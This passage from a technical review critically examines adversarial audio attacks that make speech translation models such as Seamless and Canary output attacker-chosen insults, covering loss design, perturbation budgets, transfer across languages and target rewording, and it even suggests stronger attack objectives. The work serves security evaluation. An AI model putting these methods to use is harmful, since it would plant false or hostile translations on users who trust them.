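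Small groups also weaken a conclusion about the source language. Liu and colleagues report that success depends closely on the output language but hardly at all on the language of the original recording. They base this on groups of ten cases, one for each combination of the two. Adding up those groups at a budget of 0.01 gives a different picture:

| Language | Successes with recordings in this language | Successes with output in this language |
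|---|---|---|
| English | 37/60 | 32/60 |
| Mandarin | 43/60 | 31/60 |
| German | 34/60 | 30/60 |
| French | 30/60 | 42/60 |
| Italian | 30/60 | 30/60 |
| Spanish | 25/60 | 34/60 |

The success rate varies more with the recording's language than with the output's. The recording's language makes little difference at a budget of 0.5, but nearly every attack succeeds at that budget, which leaves little room for a difference. These results don't show that Mandarin speech is inherently easier to attack than Spanish speech. There are only two speakers per language, and the Mandarin clips come from AISHELL while the Spanish ones come from VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speech. Sound quality or clip length could explain the gap just as well.

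The targets are an even narrower sample, since all five are short and hostile and none contains a name, number or date. Paraphrasing an insult changes its meaning little, so accepting "Are you crazy?" for "Are you insane?" is reasonable. If the target were "The meeting is on Tuesday", an output with "Thursday" would probably have a high ESIM even though the attack had failed. The reported rates are therefore weak evidence of how well attacks can plant a specific false fact.

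### Judging the input and the output together

Michel and colleagues, who studied attacks on text translation, require an untargeted attack to preserve the meaning of the input while destroying the meaning of the output. Scoring only the output would miss changes to the input's meaning. If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", the translation should change too, so a different output isn't a model error.

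Their formula compares the reference translation *y* with the model's translation before the attack, $y_M$, and after it, $\hat y_M$. Here *s* is any similarity score between 0 and 1, *x* is the original input and $\hat x$ is the altered one:

$$d_{\mathrm{tgt}} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\mathrm{tgt}}(y,y_M)-s_{\mathrm{tgt}}(y,\hat y_M)}{s_{\mathrm{tgt}}(y,y_M)}\right), \qquad \mathcal{S} = s_{\mathrm{src}}(x,\hat x) + d_{\mathrm{tgt}}$$

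An attack succeeds if $\mathcal{S}$ is greater than 1, meaning the output has lost more meaning than the input. In one French-to-English test, replacing words freely cut the output score by 26%, but the input's similarity to the original fell to 0.74, so $\mathcal{S}$ was just under 1. Swapping letters inside words cut the output score by 24%, but the input kept a similarity of 0.87, so $\mathcal{S}$ was 1.10. A measure based only on the output would have ranked the two attacks in the opposite order.

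Targeted attacks on speech need a different measure of the output, because destroying the original meaning isn't enough. Michel and colleagues suggest a similar change for attacks that insert a keyword, which would be scored on whether the keyword appears. For altered recordings, Liu and colleagues compare the output with both the target and the original sentence. On Seamless Large with English output and a budget of 0.1, the average ESIM was 0.90 with the target and 0.03 with the original. With a budget of 0.01, the averages were 0.55 and 0.22, so some outputs probably still carried part of what the speaker had said.

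For speech, the input half measures whether listeners still hear the original words clearly. Liu and colleagues test audio quality separately from the success rate, so an attack can count as a success even if the recording sounds terrible. Adding the two halves together wouldn't be ideal either, because near-perfect control of the output could make up for badly damaged speech. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only when a single figure is necessary. Generated music has no original sentence to preserve, so the input half would need a different definition.

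### Newer translation metrics

Several current metrics would avoid some of these problems. BLASER 2.0, which Facebook Research documents as a metric for speech and text, places the source, the translation and optionally a reference in one multilingual embedding space. With the version that needs no reference, an evaluator could enter the attacker's English sentence as the source and the German output as its translation, without having to choose a single German wording of the target. The metric also accepts audio, but entering the adversarial recording would be risky because the perturbation might distort the metric's representation of it too.

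OpenSTBench, a toolkit for evaluating speech translation, includes the neural-network metrics COMET, BLEURT and MetricX alongside the text-overlap scores BLEU and chrF++. Liu and colleagues cite COMET in support of embedding similarity, but COMET is trained on human ratings of translations, while ESIM compares general-purpose sentence embeddings. The toolkit also has versions of its translation metrics for generated speech. Applying them to Seamless would test whether the spoken output carries the attacker's sentence, which Liu and colleagues infer from the written translation.

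Some metrics also compare the translation with what the speaker originally said. Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* that, in text translation, such metrics agree better with human judgement than those that use only a reference. They are harder to apply to speech because the source is audio and a reliable transcript is often missing. In an attack, they would measure damage to the translation. A perfect targeted attack and gibberish should both score very low, so the evaluator would still need to compare the output with the target separately.

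These metrics might rank outputs better than ESIM does, but someone would still have to decide what score counts as a successful attack.

### What human readers would add

Michel and colleagues checked automatic scores against human ratings. Raters scored 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning in well-formed sentences). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. chrF, which compares sequences of characters, correlated best with the ratings, but only at 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. BLEU's correlations were 0.42 and 0.36.

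A score can fail to reflect an obvious loss. In one of their examples, the attack changed the translation "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", removing the month, but the chrF score did not drop.

The ratings are also a better basis for a pass mark than GPT-4's six paraphrases. Among the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF score above 78 out of 100. One strange paraphrase has little effect on a mark based on hundreds of human judgements. The evaluator can also use the ratings to check how many good sentences the mark would reject and how many bad ones it would accept. The six paraphrases can't be used to check the latter because all of them are meant to be correct.

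Liu and colleagues recruited 20 people to rate the sound of their audio, but they don't report asking anyone to rate the translations. For one set of attack languages and one budget, their test on Seamless Large produces 60 short sentences in each of six languages, or 360 in total. That is few enough for two native speakers per language to rate each sentence against the target without knowing how it was produced. Ideally, translations of clean recordings and deliberate near misses would be mixed in.

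Readers could also report what they understand from the subtitle alone, before they see the target. A viewer might read *Du machst mich krank* as an insult or as a complaint about catching a cold. An attack that aims for "Shame on you" but produces "You disgust me" misses its target by any strict measure, but it may offend the recipient just as much.

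## White-box experiments on altered speech

Liu and colleagues add random noise to a few seconds of real speech, then adjust the noise until the model's output matches the target exactly in every attack language or the search reaches its iteration limit.

### The loss

Each adjustment aims to lower the cross-entropy loss, summed over the tokens of the target sentence and over the attack languages:

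$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{l \in L_{\mathrm{attack}}}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M_l} -\log P\big(t_{l,m} \mid \mathrm{SE}(x+\delta),\ z^*_{<m}\big)$$

Here $t_{l,m}$ is token *m* of the target sentence in language *l*, $M_l$ is the number of tokens in that sentence, and $z^*_{<m}$ stands for the tokens before position *m*. If the English target has a loss of 5 and the German target has a loss of 4 on the same audio, an attack on both languages tries to lower the total of 9.

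Which tokens are "already in place" matters. Liu and colleagues describe their method as teacher forcing, the usual way to train a translation model, in which the decoder receives the correct sentence up to position *m* − 1 and predicts the next token, regardless of its own earlier predictions. But they define $z^*$ as the model's own predictions, and their published procedure also feeds those back to the decoder.

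Suppose a French speaker says *Il pleut*, the model translates into English, and the target is "Are you insane", with one token per word and no question mark. Partway through the search, the model still outputs "It is raining", but the probability of "Are" has reached 0.45, close to the 0.50 for "It". The table compares the two versions, using invented probabilities.

| Position | Target token | Probability after the target's words | Probability after the model's own words |
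|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | you | 0.60 (after "Are") | 0.001 (after "It") |
| 3 | insane | 0.02 (after "Are you") | 0.004 (after "It is") |
| 4 | end | 0.90 (after "Are you insane") | 0.85 (after "It is raining") |

With teacher forcing, the loss is 0.80 + 0.51 + 3.91 + 0.11 = 5.33. With the model's own words, it is 0.80 + 6.91 + 5.52 + 0.16 = 13.39, mostly because "you" is very unlikely after "It".

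Suppose the next adjustment raises "Are" to 0.55, ahead of "It", and the model outputs "Are you there". The teacher-forcing loss falls only slightly, from 5.33 to 5.13. The other loss falls from 13.39 to 5.18, because the decoder now predicts the second token with "Are" before it and the third with "Are you" before it.

The gradient does not reflect this drop because it measures how each probability responds to a tiny change in the audio while the preceding words stay fixed. Until "Are" becomes more likely than "It", part of each adjustment therefore makes "you" more likely after "It", which the attacker will never need. Teacher forcing avoids this waste, and it is faster because the decoder can compute all positions at once. However, the loss can be low while the output is still wrong. If "Are" remains slightly less likely than "It", the model outputs "It" and never gets to the later target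 words, however likely the attacker has made them after "Are".

Once the output matches the target, the loss is the same with or without teacher forcing, so the choice affects how easily the search succeeds but doesn't change the attacker's goal. Liu and colleagues don't compare the two versions. If they ran the procedure as published, teacher forcing might have raised their success rates, especially at small budgets, where many of their searches failed.

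The published procedure also stops adding terms to the loss when the model's output ends, although the formula covers the whole target. If the model output only two words, the loss would leave out most of the target "Who do you think you're talking to?" until the output grew longer.

### Limiting the perturbation

Liu and colleagues enforce the budget by passing every sample of the perturbation through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying the result by ε. Cutting off larger values would also enforce the budget, but samples beyond the limit would have no gradient. Because tanh flattens gradually, the search can still adjust most of them.

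As printed, the procedure overwrites the perturbation with its scaled version in every iteration. At a budget of 0.1, a sample of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.01 (0.1 × tanh(0.1)) on the next pass and to about 0.001 on the one after. The program presumably stores the unscaled perturbation and scales a copy, because otherwise the attack could use very little of its budget.

A band-pass filter then removes frequencies below 1 kHz and above 4 kHz. Audio with 16,000 samples per second can contain frequencies up to 8 kHz, so the filter leaves the attacker three-eighths of the range. Liu and colleagues added it to make the perturbation less noticeable and to help it generalise, but they report no attack without it, so it's unclear whether the filter raises or lowers the success rate, or by how much.

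Filtering after the limit also means that ε isn't a strict maximum. For example, a 1.5 kHz square wave that jumps between +ε and −ε consists of a 1.5 kHz sine wave with a peak of 1.27ε, plus weaker sine waves at 4.5 kHz and above that flatten the peaks. The filter removes the weaker waves and leaves a peak of 1.27ε, which is about 2 decibels above ε. This excess is small compared with the 20 decibels between budgets of 0.1 and 0.01.

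### English output on four Seamless models

For their broadest comparison, Liu and colleagues used English as the only attack language and attacked each model with the same 12 recordings and five target sentences.

| Model | Successes, ε = 0.5 | Successes, ε = 0.1 | Exact matches, ε = 0.1 | Successes, ε = 0.01 | Exact matches, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seamless Medium | 60/60 | 57/60 | at most 53 | 44/60 | at most 37 |
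| Seamless M4T v2 | 57/60 | 54/60 | at most 51 | 25/60 | at most 20 |
| Seamless Large | 59/60 | 52/60 | at most 47 | 32/60 | at most 25 |
| Seamless Expressive | 55/60 | 49/60 | at most 41 | 36/60 | at most 30 |

The limits on exact matches are estimates based on the published averages. When all ten English outputs in a group matched the target, their average NSCORE was about 0.985. On M4T v2 at a budget of 0.01, the 60 scores add up to about 20.2, which allows at most 20 exact matches, and only if every other output scored zero. At least about five of the 25 successes were therefore paraphrases or near misses, and whether they count as successes depends on the pass mark.

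Even with that discount, this is strong evidence that an attacker who has the weights can choose what these models output. Across the four models, 88% of attacks succeeded at a budget of 0.1 and 57% at 0.01. The attacks at 0.5 add little to this evidence, because a perturbation that can reach half of full scale may be louder than the speech.

The ranking of the models is much less certain. Expressive was the hardest to attack at 0.5 and 0.1 but the second easiest at 0.01, where M4T v2 was the hardest. Chance could easily account for the widest gap at 0.1, 57 against 49, because it is the largest of six possible comparisons. The gap between Medium and M4T v2 at 0.01, 44 against 25, is too wide to be explained so easily by chance. Medium was the easiest target at all three budgets and is also the smallest of the SeamlessM4T models. Larger models may be harder to attack, but results from a single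 small model can't establish that.

A failed search doesn't prove that no suitable perturbation exists, since more iterations or a different random start might have found one. Liu and colleagues don't state their maximum number of iterations. Their rates are therefore lower bounds on how often a white-box attacker could succeed. However, the search stops at the first exact match, so some target tokens may have outscored the alternatives by too little for the match to hold under beam search.

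### The speaker's language and the output language

Liu and colleagues also attacked Seamless Large with one attack language at a time, for every combination of six recording languages and six output languages. They tested ten cases per combination at each budget, or 360 in total. The attack succeeded in 339 cases at a budget of 0.5, 305 at 0.1 and 199 at 0.01, so it is not limited to English output.

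These are the results behind their claim that the output language matters and the speaker's language hardly does. Their explanation is that Seamless maps all speech into a shared space of meanings and doesn't need to know the input language. Adding up the groups at a budget of 0.1 gives the following totals, each out of 60:

| Language | Successes with recordings in this language | Successes with output in this language |
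|---|---|---|
| English | 53 | 52 |
| Mandarin | 55 | 54 |
| German | 49 | 41 |
| French | 48 | 57 |
| Italian | 56 | 55 |
| Spanish | 44 | 46 |

The totals range from 41 to 57 by output language and from 44 to 56 by recording language. The output language makes somewhat more difference, but the recording language clearly matters too. If all cases were independent and had the same chance of success, differences as large as those between the output languages would arise less than once in a thousand experiments, and differences as large as those between the recording languages about once in fifty.

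At a budget of 0.01, the order reverses. Chance would produce differences this large between the output languages about one time in five, but would produce those seen between the recording languages only about one time in fifty, again. The independence assumption makes all these results look more certain than they are, but it applies to both sides of the comparison.

However, each language has only two recordings, so one unusual recording can change a total a lot. The Spanish total of 44, for example, could combine 29 successes in 30 attempts on one recording with only 15 in 30 on the other.

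The recordings also come from different collections. Developers of speech synthesis use VCTK and AISHELL-3, the sources of the English and Mandarin recordings, and synthesis needs clean audio. Grouping the results by collection gives the same order at both budgets:

| Source of the recordings | Languages | Successes, ε = 0.1 | Successes, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK and AISHELL-3 | English, Mandarin | 108/120 (90%) | 80/120 (67%) |
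| Common Voice | German, French, Italian | 153/180 (85%) | 94/180 (52%) |
| VoxPopuli | Spanish | 44/60 (73%) | 25/60 (42%) |

Loudness could explain some of this, because the same budget allows a perturbation that is stronger relative to a quiet recording than to a loud one. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in their attacks on speech recognition by fixing the ratio of speech energy to perturbation energy. Liu and colleagues don't report the loudness of their recordings.

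The untranslation attack by Wu and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, because all its recordings for this test came from Common Voice, with 200 for each language pair. On M4T v2, the attack succeeded in an average of 85% of cases with English speech and 74% with Spanish speech. So the speaker's language, or something closely tied to it, can affect the success rate even within one collection. But the attack's target is the model's own transcript, and Wu and colleagues suspect that this target was harder to reach in Spanish because the model recognizes Spanish less well. The effect may not carry over to attacks that target a chosen sentence, such as "Shame on you", because that target doesn't depend on the transcript.

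In six of the 36 language combinations in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the recording and the output are in the same language, so the model is doing speech recognition rather than translation. At a budget of 0.1, attacks succeeded in 45 of 60 recognition cases (75%) and 260 of 300 translation cases (87%). At 0.01, both rates were 55%. These results give no sign that translation is harder to attack than recognition by the same model, although the small number of recordings limits this comparison too.

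### Changing only the first word

The first-word experiment by Wu and colleagues seems to contradict these results. The translations kept an average similarity of about 0.70 with the originals, and they concluded that attacks on meaning are difficult within a reasonable budget. But Liu and colleagues used the same model (M4T v2) and the same budget of 0.01, with English output, and produced their chosen sentence in 25 of 60 cases.

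The main reason for the difference is the objective. Wu and colleagues looked only at the first token of the translation, using the loss

$$L = -\log p + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2$$

where *p* is the probability of the original first token and the second term penalises large perturbations. As printed, lowering this loss would raise *p* and make the original word more certain. The first term presumably has the wrong sign, since the attack did change the first word.

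The attack stops as soon as any other word scores higher than the original one. When "Is" replaced "Does" in the question about a painful arm, the features could still represent the same question, and the loss did not push the rest of the sentence towards a different meaning.

Liu and colleagues' loss covers every token, and their search continues until the whole sentence matches the target. This attack is harder because one particular word must score highest at each position. But when it succeeds, it replaces the translation's meaning, while the easier attack can succeed without changing it.

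The two attacks probably also differed in how much of the 0.01 amplitude limit they used. Wu and colleagues penalised large perturbations and stopped as soon as the first token changed, so many of their perturbations may have stayed well below the limit. Liu and colleagues limited the amplitude but didn't penalise perturbations within that limit.

Changing the first word sometimes damaged the meaning. "On this occasion, he was made a knight" became "on this occasion, and then the cavalry", with a similarity of only 0.415. In another example, a public agency responsible for welcoming foreigners became responsible for receiving "stranded persons". The similarity was 0.679, close to the average of 0.70, although the sentence now describes different people. That average can therefore hide errors that would matter to a reader.

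Wu and colleagues checked this by reading translations from French. They counted an attack as successful if any key information was lost. By that standard 28% succeeded, even though the loss function wasn't designed to damage content. This result is more informative than the average similarity. They compare it with a success rate of 85% for their untranslation attack, but the comparison favours the new attack, which kept searching until the whole output was in the source language or the iterations ran out, while the older one stopped at the first changed token.

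Liu and colleagues' results support Wu and colleagues' point about small budgets. Wu and colleagues' recordings were French and German speech from Common Voice, which Liu and colleagues also used for those languages. On Seamless Large with English output, Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded for these two languages in only 7 of 20 cases at a budget of 0.01, but in 17 of 20 at 0.1. Replacing the meaning of a recording is therefore difficult for this method at the smaller budget but not at the larger one.

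Neither team discusses the other's result, although the teams share several members. A direct test would run the whole-sentence loss on Wu and colleagues' 1,000 recordings, with the same model and budget. A second test could use an untargeted loss that covers the whole translation. If that also left the meaning intact, the case for semantic robustness would be much stronger.

### Replications and stronger objectives

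Liu and colleagues released their paper on 2 March 2025 and revised it three days later. In a reworded abstract, they describe the perturbation method as an adaptation of speech recognition attacks to translation, which is fairer than the paper's claim that the older techniques are ineffective.

No other team appears to have repeated the experiments on chosen translations. Anyone repeating them would have to guess the pass marks and the maximum number of iterations, either of which could change the success rates. Wu and colleagues released materials for evaluating their untranslation attack, which makes their results easier to check.

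Wu and colleagues also provide the most relevant evidence on better objectives. They found the usual cross-entropy loss hard to optimise because it treats one token as right and all others as equally wrong. They replaced it with a loss based on soft labels, which are the probabilities the decoder assigns to all tokens when it transcribes the speech. If the transcript begins with "It", for example, "This" also gets some probability, and the attack is optimised to reproduce both values. Soft labels and a second new loss together raised the average success rate modestly, from 90.8% to 93.5%. Plain cross-entropy was already good enough for most cases in that task.

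A similar method, which neither team tried, might help more with chosen sentences at a budget of 0.01, where there is far more room for improvement. A recording about the weather can't provide soft labels for "Are you insane?", but the attacker could synthesise speech of the target sentence and record the decoder's probabilities for that audio.

Xie and colleagues show how much the search method can matter, though they studied untargeted attacks on speech recognition. Their attack receives only the beginning of a sentence, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a perturbation for the following three seconds. At its best setting, it raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recognition model, from 2% to 36%. When it could act without delay, it did better than a standard gradient attack that had the whole recording. An attacker with more information should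 do at least as well, so the gradient attack had evidently not found the best perturbation. Liu and colleagues could also have missed better perturbations in the 35 cases where their attack failed on M4T v2.

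## Does an attack carry over to languages it was not optimised for?

In most of the tests so far, Liu and colleagues scored each attack in the language they had optimised it for. But a viewer may choose any of the 96 languages Seamless can write, and optimising for all of them would take a long time. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether audio optimised for a few "seen" output languages also produces the attacker's sentence in unseen ones. It often does on Seamless Large, and optimising for more languages helps a lot. They explain that if the model maps all speech into a space of meanings its languages share, optimising for several output languages at once should move the audio towards the meaning of the attacker's sentence.

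### Why shared meanings would help

The decoder uses the same features for every output language. This works well enough for usable translation of ordinary speech. But a perturbation may produce features that no ordinary speech does, and those features are not guaranteed to produce equivalent sentences in every language.

Liu and colleagues describe a "semantic center" that the perturbation approaches as the attacker adds languages. As a toy example, suppose the features were a single number, and the decoder produced the target sentence in English for values from 0 to 10, in Mandarin from 4 to 14, and in Italian from 3 to 9. If an English-only attack is equally likely to end up anywhere from 0 to 10, it also works in Italian 60% of the time. An attack on both English and Mandarin has to end up between 4 and 10, so it works in Italian about 83% of the time. Adding Mandarin helps only because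 the Italian range covers most of the overlap between the other two. If Italian covered 0 to 4 instead, adding Mandarin would cut the Italian success rate from 40% to zero.

The best causal evidence that models share meanings across languages comes from written text. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model Llama 2 7B translates single words. They ran it on several prompts that translate "book" between different pairs of languages, recorded its internal activations at the end of the word, and averaged them. They then gave it a prompt to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese and replaced the activations at the end of "lemon" with the average. The model wrote the Chinese word for "book". Averaging improved the translation, whereas it should have produced a useless mixture if the model kept a separate version of each concept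 for each language. Six other language models behaved similarly.

This is close to what Liu and colleagues propose, since averaging over languages should cancel whatever is specific to each one. However, Dumas and colleagues used activations from ordinary prompts, and a model could represent ordinary input in a shared space without representing an attacker's audio there.

The evidence for speech is weaker. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of three models, including Seamless, for the same sentences in 30 languages. The activations differed more between languages for speech than for text. In a middle layer of the Seamless encoders, written sentences clustered mainly by meaning, while spoken ones still clustered by language or language family.

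Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, tested w2v-BERT 2.0, the type of speech encoder that Seamless uses, before any training on translation. They fitted a linear map from its features to a space of text embeddings and checked whether the nearest of about 350 English sentences was the right one. A single map fitted to all languages was right 47% of the time on average across 39 languages other than English, compared with 36% for maps fitted to one language each, so the encoder represents some of the meaning in a way that is shared across languages. But for most of the nine models they tested, accuracy dropped substantially when the map was applied to a language left out of its training.

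Both speech studies varied the input language. The attack keeps the audio fixed and varies the output language, so it tests a different part of the model.

### From one attack language to four

Liu and colleagues optimised audio for English alone, then added Mandarin, German and French one at a time. They scored each version in all six test languages. Italian and Spanish were never attack languages, so they are the fairest comparison. The table combines the successes in those two languages on Seamless Large, out of 120.

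| Attack languages | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39 | 36 | 35 |
| English, Mandarin | 93 | 69 | 41 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 107 | 100 | 55 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 111 | 108 | 79 |

At a budget of 0.1, the joint success rate rose from 30% to 90%, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. It isn't due to a lenient success threshold either, because the average ESIM more than doubled in both languages, from 0.31 to 0.70 in Italian and from 0.33 to 0.74 in Spanish. At a budget of 0.01, the overall improvement is also clear, but the first step, from 35 to 41, could easily be due to chance.

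Averaging over all unseen languages would give a different impression, because the first row has five of them and the last has only two. At a budget of 0.01, that average rises from 25% to 41% when Mandarin is added to the attack, while the rate for Italian and Spanish alone rises only from 29% to 34%. Removing Mandarin, the hardest language to reach from English at that budget, raises the average slightly. Most of the remaining difference comes from German and French, which gained 15 and 13 successes out of 60, compared with two for Italian and four for Spanish.

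In the first row of the table, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the English successes from 32 to 59 out of 60, but the Italian and Spanish ones only from 35 to 39 out of 120. Their average ESIM did increase, from about 0.23 to 0.39, so the Italian and Spanish outputs came closer to the target, but few more of them counted as successes. A louder perturbation apparently makes it easier to get the English sentence in ways that don't carry over to other languages. That fits the toy example, in which optimising for English alone can leave the attack far from the other languages.

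Some of those 35 successes at the smallest budget may be false positives. Liu and colleagues don't report a baseline of how many translations of the unaltered recordings would pass.

They also do not report checking that the outputs were in the requested language. Wu and colleagues' attack shows that a perturbation can make the model ignore the language token. If audio optimised for English made Seamless write "Are you insane?" in English for a user who had asked for Italian, a multilingual embedding model would still place it close to the Italian target. Running a language detector on the outputs could quickly show whether this happened.

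### Number of languages, kinship or a longer search?

Liu and colleagues always added the languages in the same order, so the last row of the table differs from the one above it both in having a fourth language and in that language being French. French, Italian and Spanish all descend from Latin and share much of their vocabulary and grammar. French might help for that reason, even if an unrelated fourth language would not.

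At a budget of 0.01, French brought 24 additional successes in Italian and Spanish, compared with 14 for German and 6 for Mandarin. The close relationship of French to Italian and Spanish could therefore account for over half of the improvement, which seriously complicates the interpretation.

The results at larger budgets give more support to the shared-meaning hypothesis. Mandarin brought 33 additional successes at 0.1 and 54 at 0.5. It is unrelated to Italian and Spanish and uses a different script, so this is the study's best evidence that the transfer depends on something more general than language family. French brought only eight and four more, but most cases had already succeeded by then. How closely a language is related to English doesn't predict the results well either. At 0.1, English-only audio succeeded more often in Mandarin (19 out of 60) than in Italian (14).

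Still, there is some independent evidence that Seamless processes related languages in similar ways. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) looked for neurons in the decoder of SeamlessM4T v2 that respond to one particular input language. They identified these neurons separately for spoken and written input, then measured the overlap between the two sets on a scale where 0 means chance. At the first token, the overlap was mainly within the same language (0.46), and it was below chance for related languages (−0.17). By the sixth token, the two scores were almost equal (0.18 and 0.19), while the overlap for unrelated languages remained far below chance.

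The study covered only five input languages and kept the output in English. Its findings make it more plausible that how closely languages are related affects how well an attack carries over, but it did not measure this effect.

Adding languages can also lengthen the search. An English-only search stops at the first perfect English sentence, while a four-language search keeps adjusting the audio. The extra iterations might make the result more robust regardless of which languages are in the loss. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by running the English-only optimisation for as many iterations as the four-language version needed, then testing the resulting audio in Italian and Spanish.

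Separating the effect of how closely languages are related from the effect of how many are optimised for would take different attacks. One could optimise each attack for English and one of the other five languages, then test whether adding French makes it work better on Spanish than adding Mandarin does. With 60 cases per pair, this would take 300 optimisations per budget, fewer than the 360 that Liu and colleagues ran for their single-language comparison.

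### Languages with little training data

All six test languages are widely spoken and have plenty of text and recordings to train on. Many of the other languages Seamless can output as text have far less, and there are reasons to expect attacks to transfer less well to them.

In all three models that Lee and colleagues studied, speech and text were less similar for languages with little data than for languages with a lot. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier found a similar gap, and larger models did not close it. In the OmniASR family of speech models, increasing the size from 300 million to 7 billion parameters raised the accuracy of their test from 14% to 68% for languages with the most data, but only from 6% to 12% for those with the least.

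The most relevant result concerns output languages, though again in text. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM, a language model trained mainly on European languages. Shared concepts appeared early, but the averaged activations improved translation into English more than into Mandarin, and into Mandarin more than into Russian. The three languages' shares of the training data follow the same order. An attack optimised for English, German and French might therefore be less successful when the output is in a language such as Khmer.

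Anyone testing whether an attack carries over to other languages should also translate clean recordings of a person saying the target sentence. If the Khmer translation of a genuine "Are you insane?" is poor, a low score for the attack may only mean that the model translates poorly into Khmer. Liu and colleagues don't report scores for clean recordings of the target sentence in any language, although this matters less for the six they chose.

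### Canary

Canary supports four languages, so Liu and colleagues started with English and added French, German and Spanish. They made ten attempts per combination. Each cell in the table gives the number of successes at budgets of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, in that order.

| Attack languages | English output | French output | German output | Spanish output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4, 4, 3 | 2, 4, 1 | 2, 6, 1 | 1, 3, 1 |
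| English, French | 8, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 6 | 6, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 4 |
| English, French, German | 10, 10, 9 | 10, 8, 8 | 10, 10, 9 | 6, 5, 6 |
| All four | 10, 10, 8 | 10, 9, 8 | 10, 10, 9 | 10, 10, 7 |

The English-only attack is surprisingly weak even when the output is English. At a budget of 0.1 it succeeded in four out of ten cases, compared with 52 out of 60 on Seamless Large, and raising the budget to 0.5 didn't help. Optimising the attack for French as well doubled the English successes.

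This improvement in a seen language, from 11 successes in 30 to 24 in 30, is unlikely to be chance. If it is not chance, the second language must have made a good perturbation easier to find. Shared meanings don't easily explain the improvement, because any audio that makes Canary write the target in both English and French also makes it write the English version, so the English-only search could have found the same audio. A longer search doesn't explain it either, because an English-only attack that never matched the target had already used all its iterations.

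One possible reason is that the published loss ignores any part of the target beyond the end of the model's output. A very short English output would then leave the search only a small part of the target to optimise towards, while a longer French output from the same audio would leave it more. Liu and colleagues don't investigate the cause. The weak results with English alone are probably due more to the search method than to any robustness of Canary, since the attack succeeded against the same model in almost every case once it included three languages.

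Spanish is unseen in the first three rows, where it has 5, 13 and 17 successes out of 30 across the three budgets. This rise resembles the pattern on Seamless, but English successes also rose, from 11 to 24 to 29. The ratio of Spanish to English successes rose only from 45% to 54% to 59%, so most of the gain in Spanish may come from attacks that previously failed in every language. On Seamless Large at a budget of 0.1, the same ratio, using the average of Italian and Spanish, rose from 35% to 93%, which is much better evidence of improved transfer.

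The counts in individual cells are too small to support finer comparisons. With English as the only attack language at 0.1, German has six successes and English has four. The German outputs had an average ESIM of only 0.30, so some poor ones probably met the pass mark. With generated music, transfer rose similarly on both models as Liu and colleagues added attack languages.

### Replacing the target with a wording that suits the model

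An attacker can also choose a sentence that survives translation better. Liu and colleagues call this target cycle optimisation. It uses Seamless's ability to translate written text, so it happens before any work on the audio:

1. Translate the English target into another language and back, and repeat this through several languages.
2. Record every English sentence that comes back.
3. Use the most frequent one as the new target.

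The German word *verrückt* can mean "insane" or "crazy". Translating "Are you insane?" into German and back may therefore produce *Bist du verrückt?* and then "Are you crazy?". Further rounds of translation are likely to leave that wording unchanged.

Three of the five targets changed in the experiment: "Are you insane?" became "Are you crazy?", "Shame on you" became "You should be ashamed", and "You make me sick" became "You made me sick". Because the other two stayed the same, Liu and colleagues tested the method only on these three. On Seamless Large, the average ESIM and NSCORE improved at all three budgets, especially in Italian and Spanish.

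This suggests that Seamless produces some wordings more readily than others, and that these are easier targets. A common phrase is likely to start with a higher probability, so the perturbation has less to change. Its translations into the attack languages are also more likely to agree in meaning. If "insane" were translated as a clinical term in one language and a casual insult in another, the loss would push the audio towards two slightly different meanings.

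Liu and colleagues say the new targets are closer to the model's central meaning, but the targets may simply be more common. Körner and colleagues saw something similar in their averaging experiment. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and averaging over several languages changed EuroLLM's translation from "avocado" to "attorney". They conclude that averaging favours the dominant sense that the languages share, and that some apparent gains in translation quality are changes of this kind. Repeated translation could have the same effect on near-synonyms, leaving the attacker with the most generic version of the sentence.

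The reported gains are also hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't state whether they scored the new outputs against the original target sentence, "Are you insane?", or the new one. If they used the new one, both the attack and the standard for judging it changed. Scoring both sets of outputs against the original sentence would show whether the new attack gets closer to what the attacker first wanted.

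With this method, the attacker loses some control over the exact wording. Getting "crazy" instead of "insane" hardly matters for an insult, but it would matter in "The defendant is insane", where "insane" has a legal meaning. "You made me sick" changes the meaning more, since it sounds like a complaint about a past illness. Mandarin verbs don't mark tense, so translating through Mandarin may well have caused the change in tense.

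Control over wording is also weaker in unseen languages. At a budget of 0.1, with English, Mandarin and German as the attack languages, the attack succeeded in French in 53 of 60 cases. Adding French to the attack languages raised this only to 57, but the average ESIM rose from 0.73 to 0.94. Optimising for French therefore improved the match to the target sentence much more than the success rate. In Italian, which remained unseen, the average ESIM of 0.70 with four attack languages allows at most about 42 exact matches among 60 outputs, so at least 11 of the 53 Italian successes were looser versions of the target.

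Canary accepts only speech, so an attacker would have to run the translation cycle on a different model. The wording chosen using that model might not work best on Canary.

### Backdoors that spread between languages

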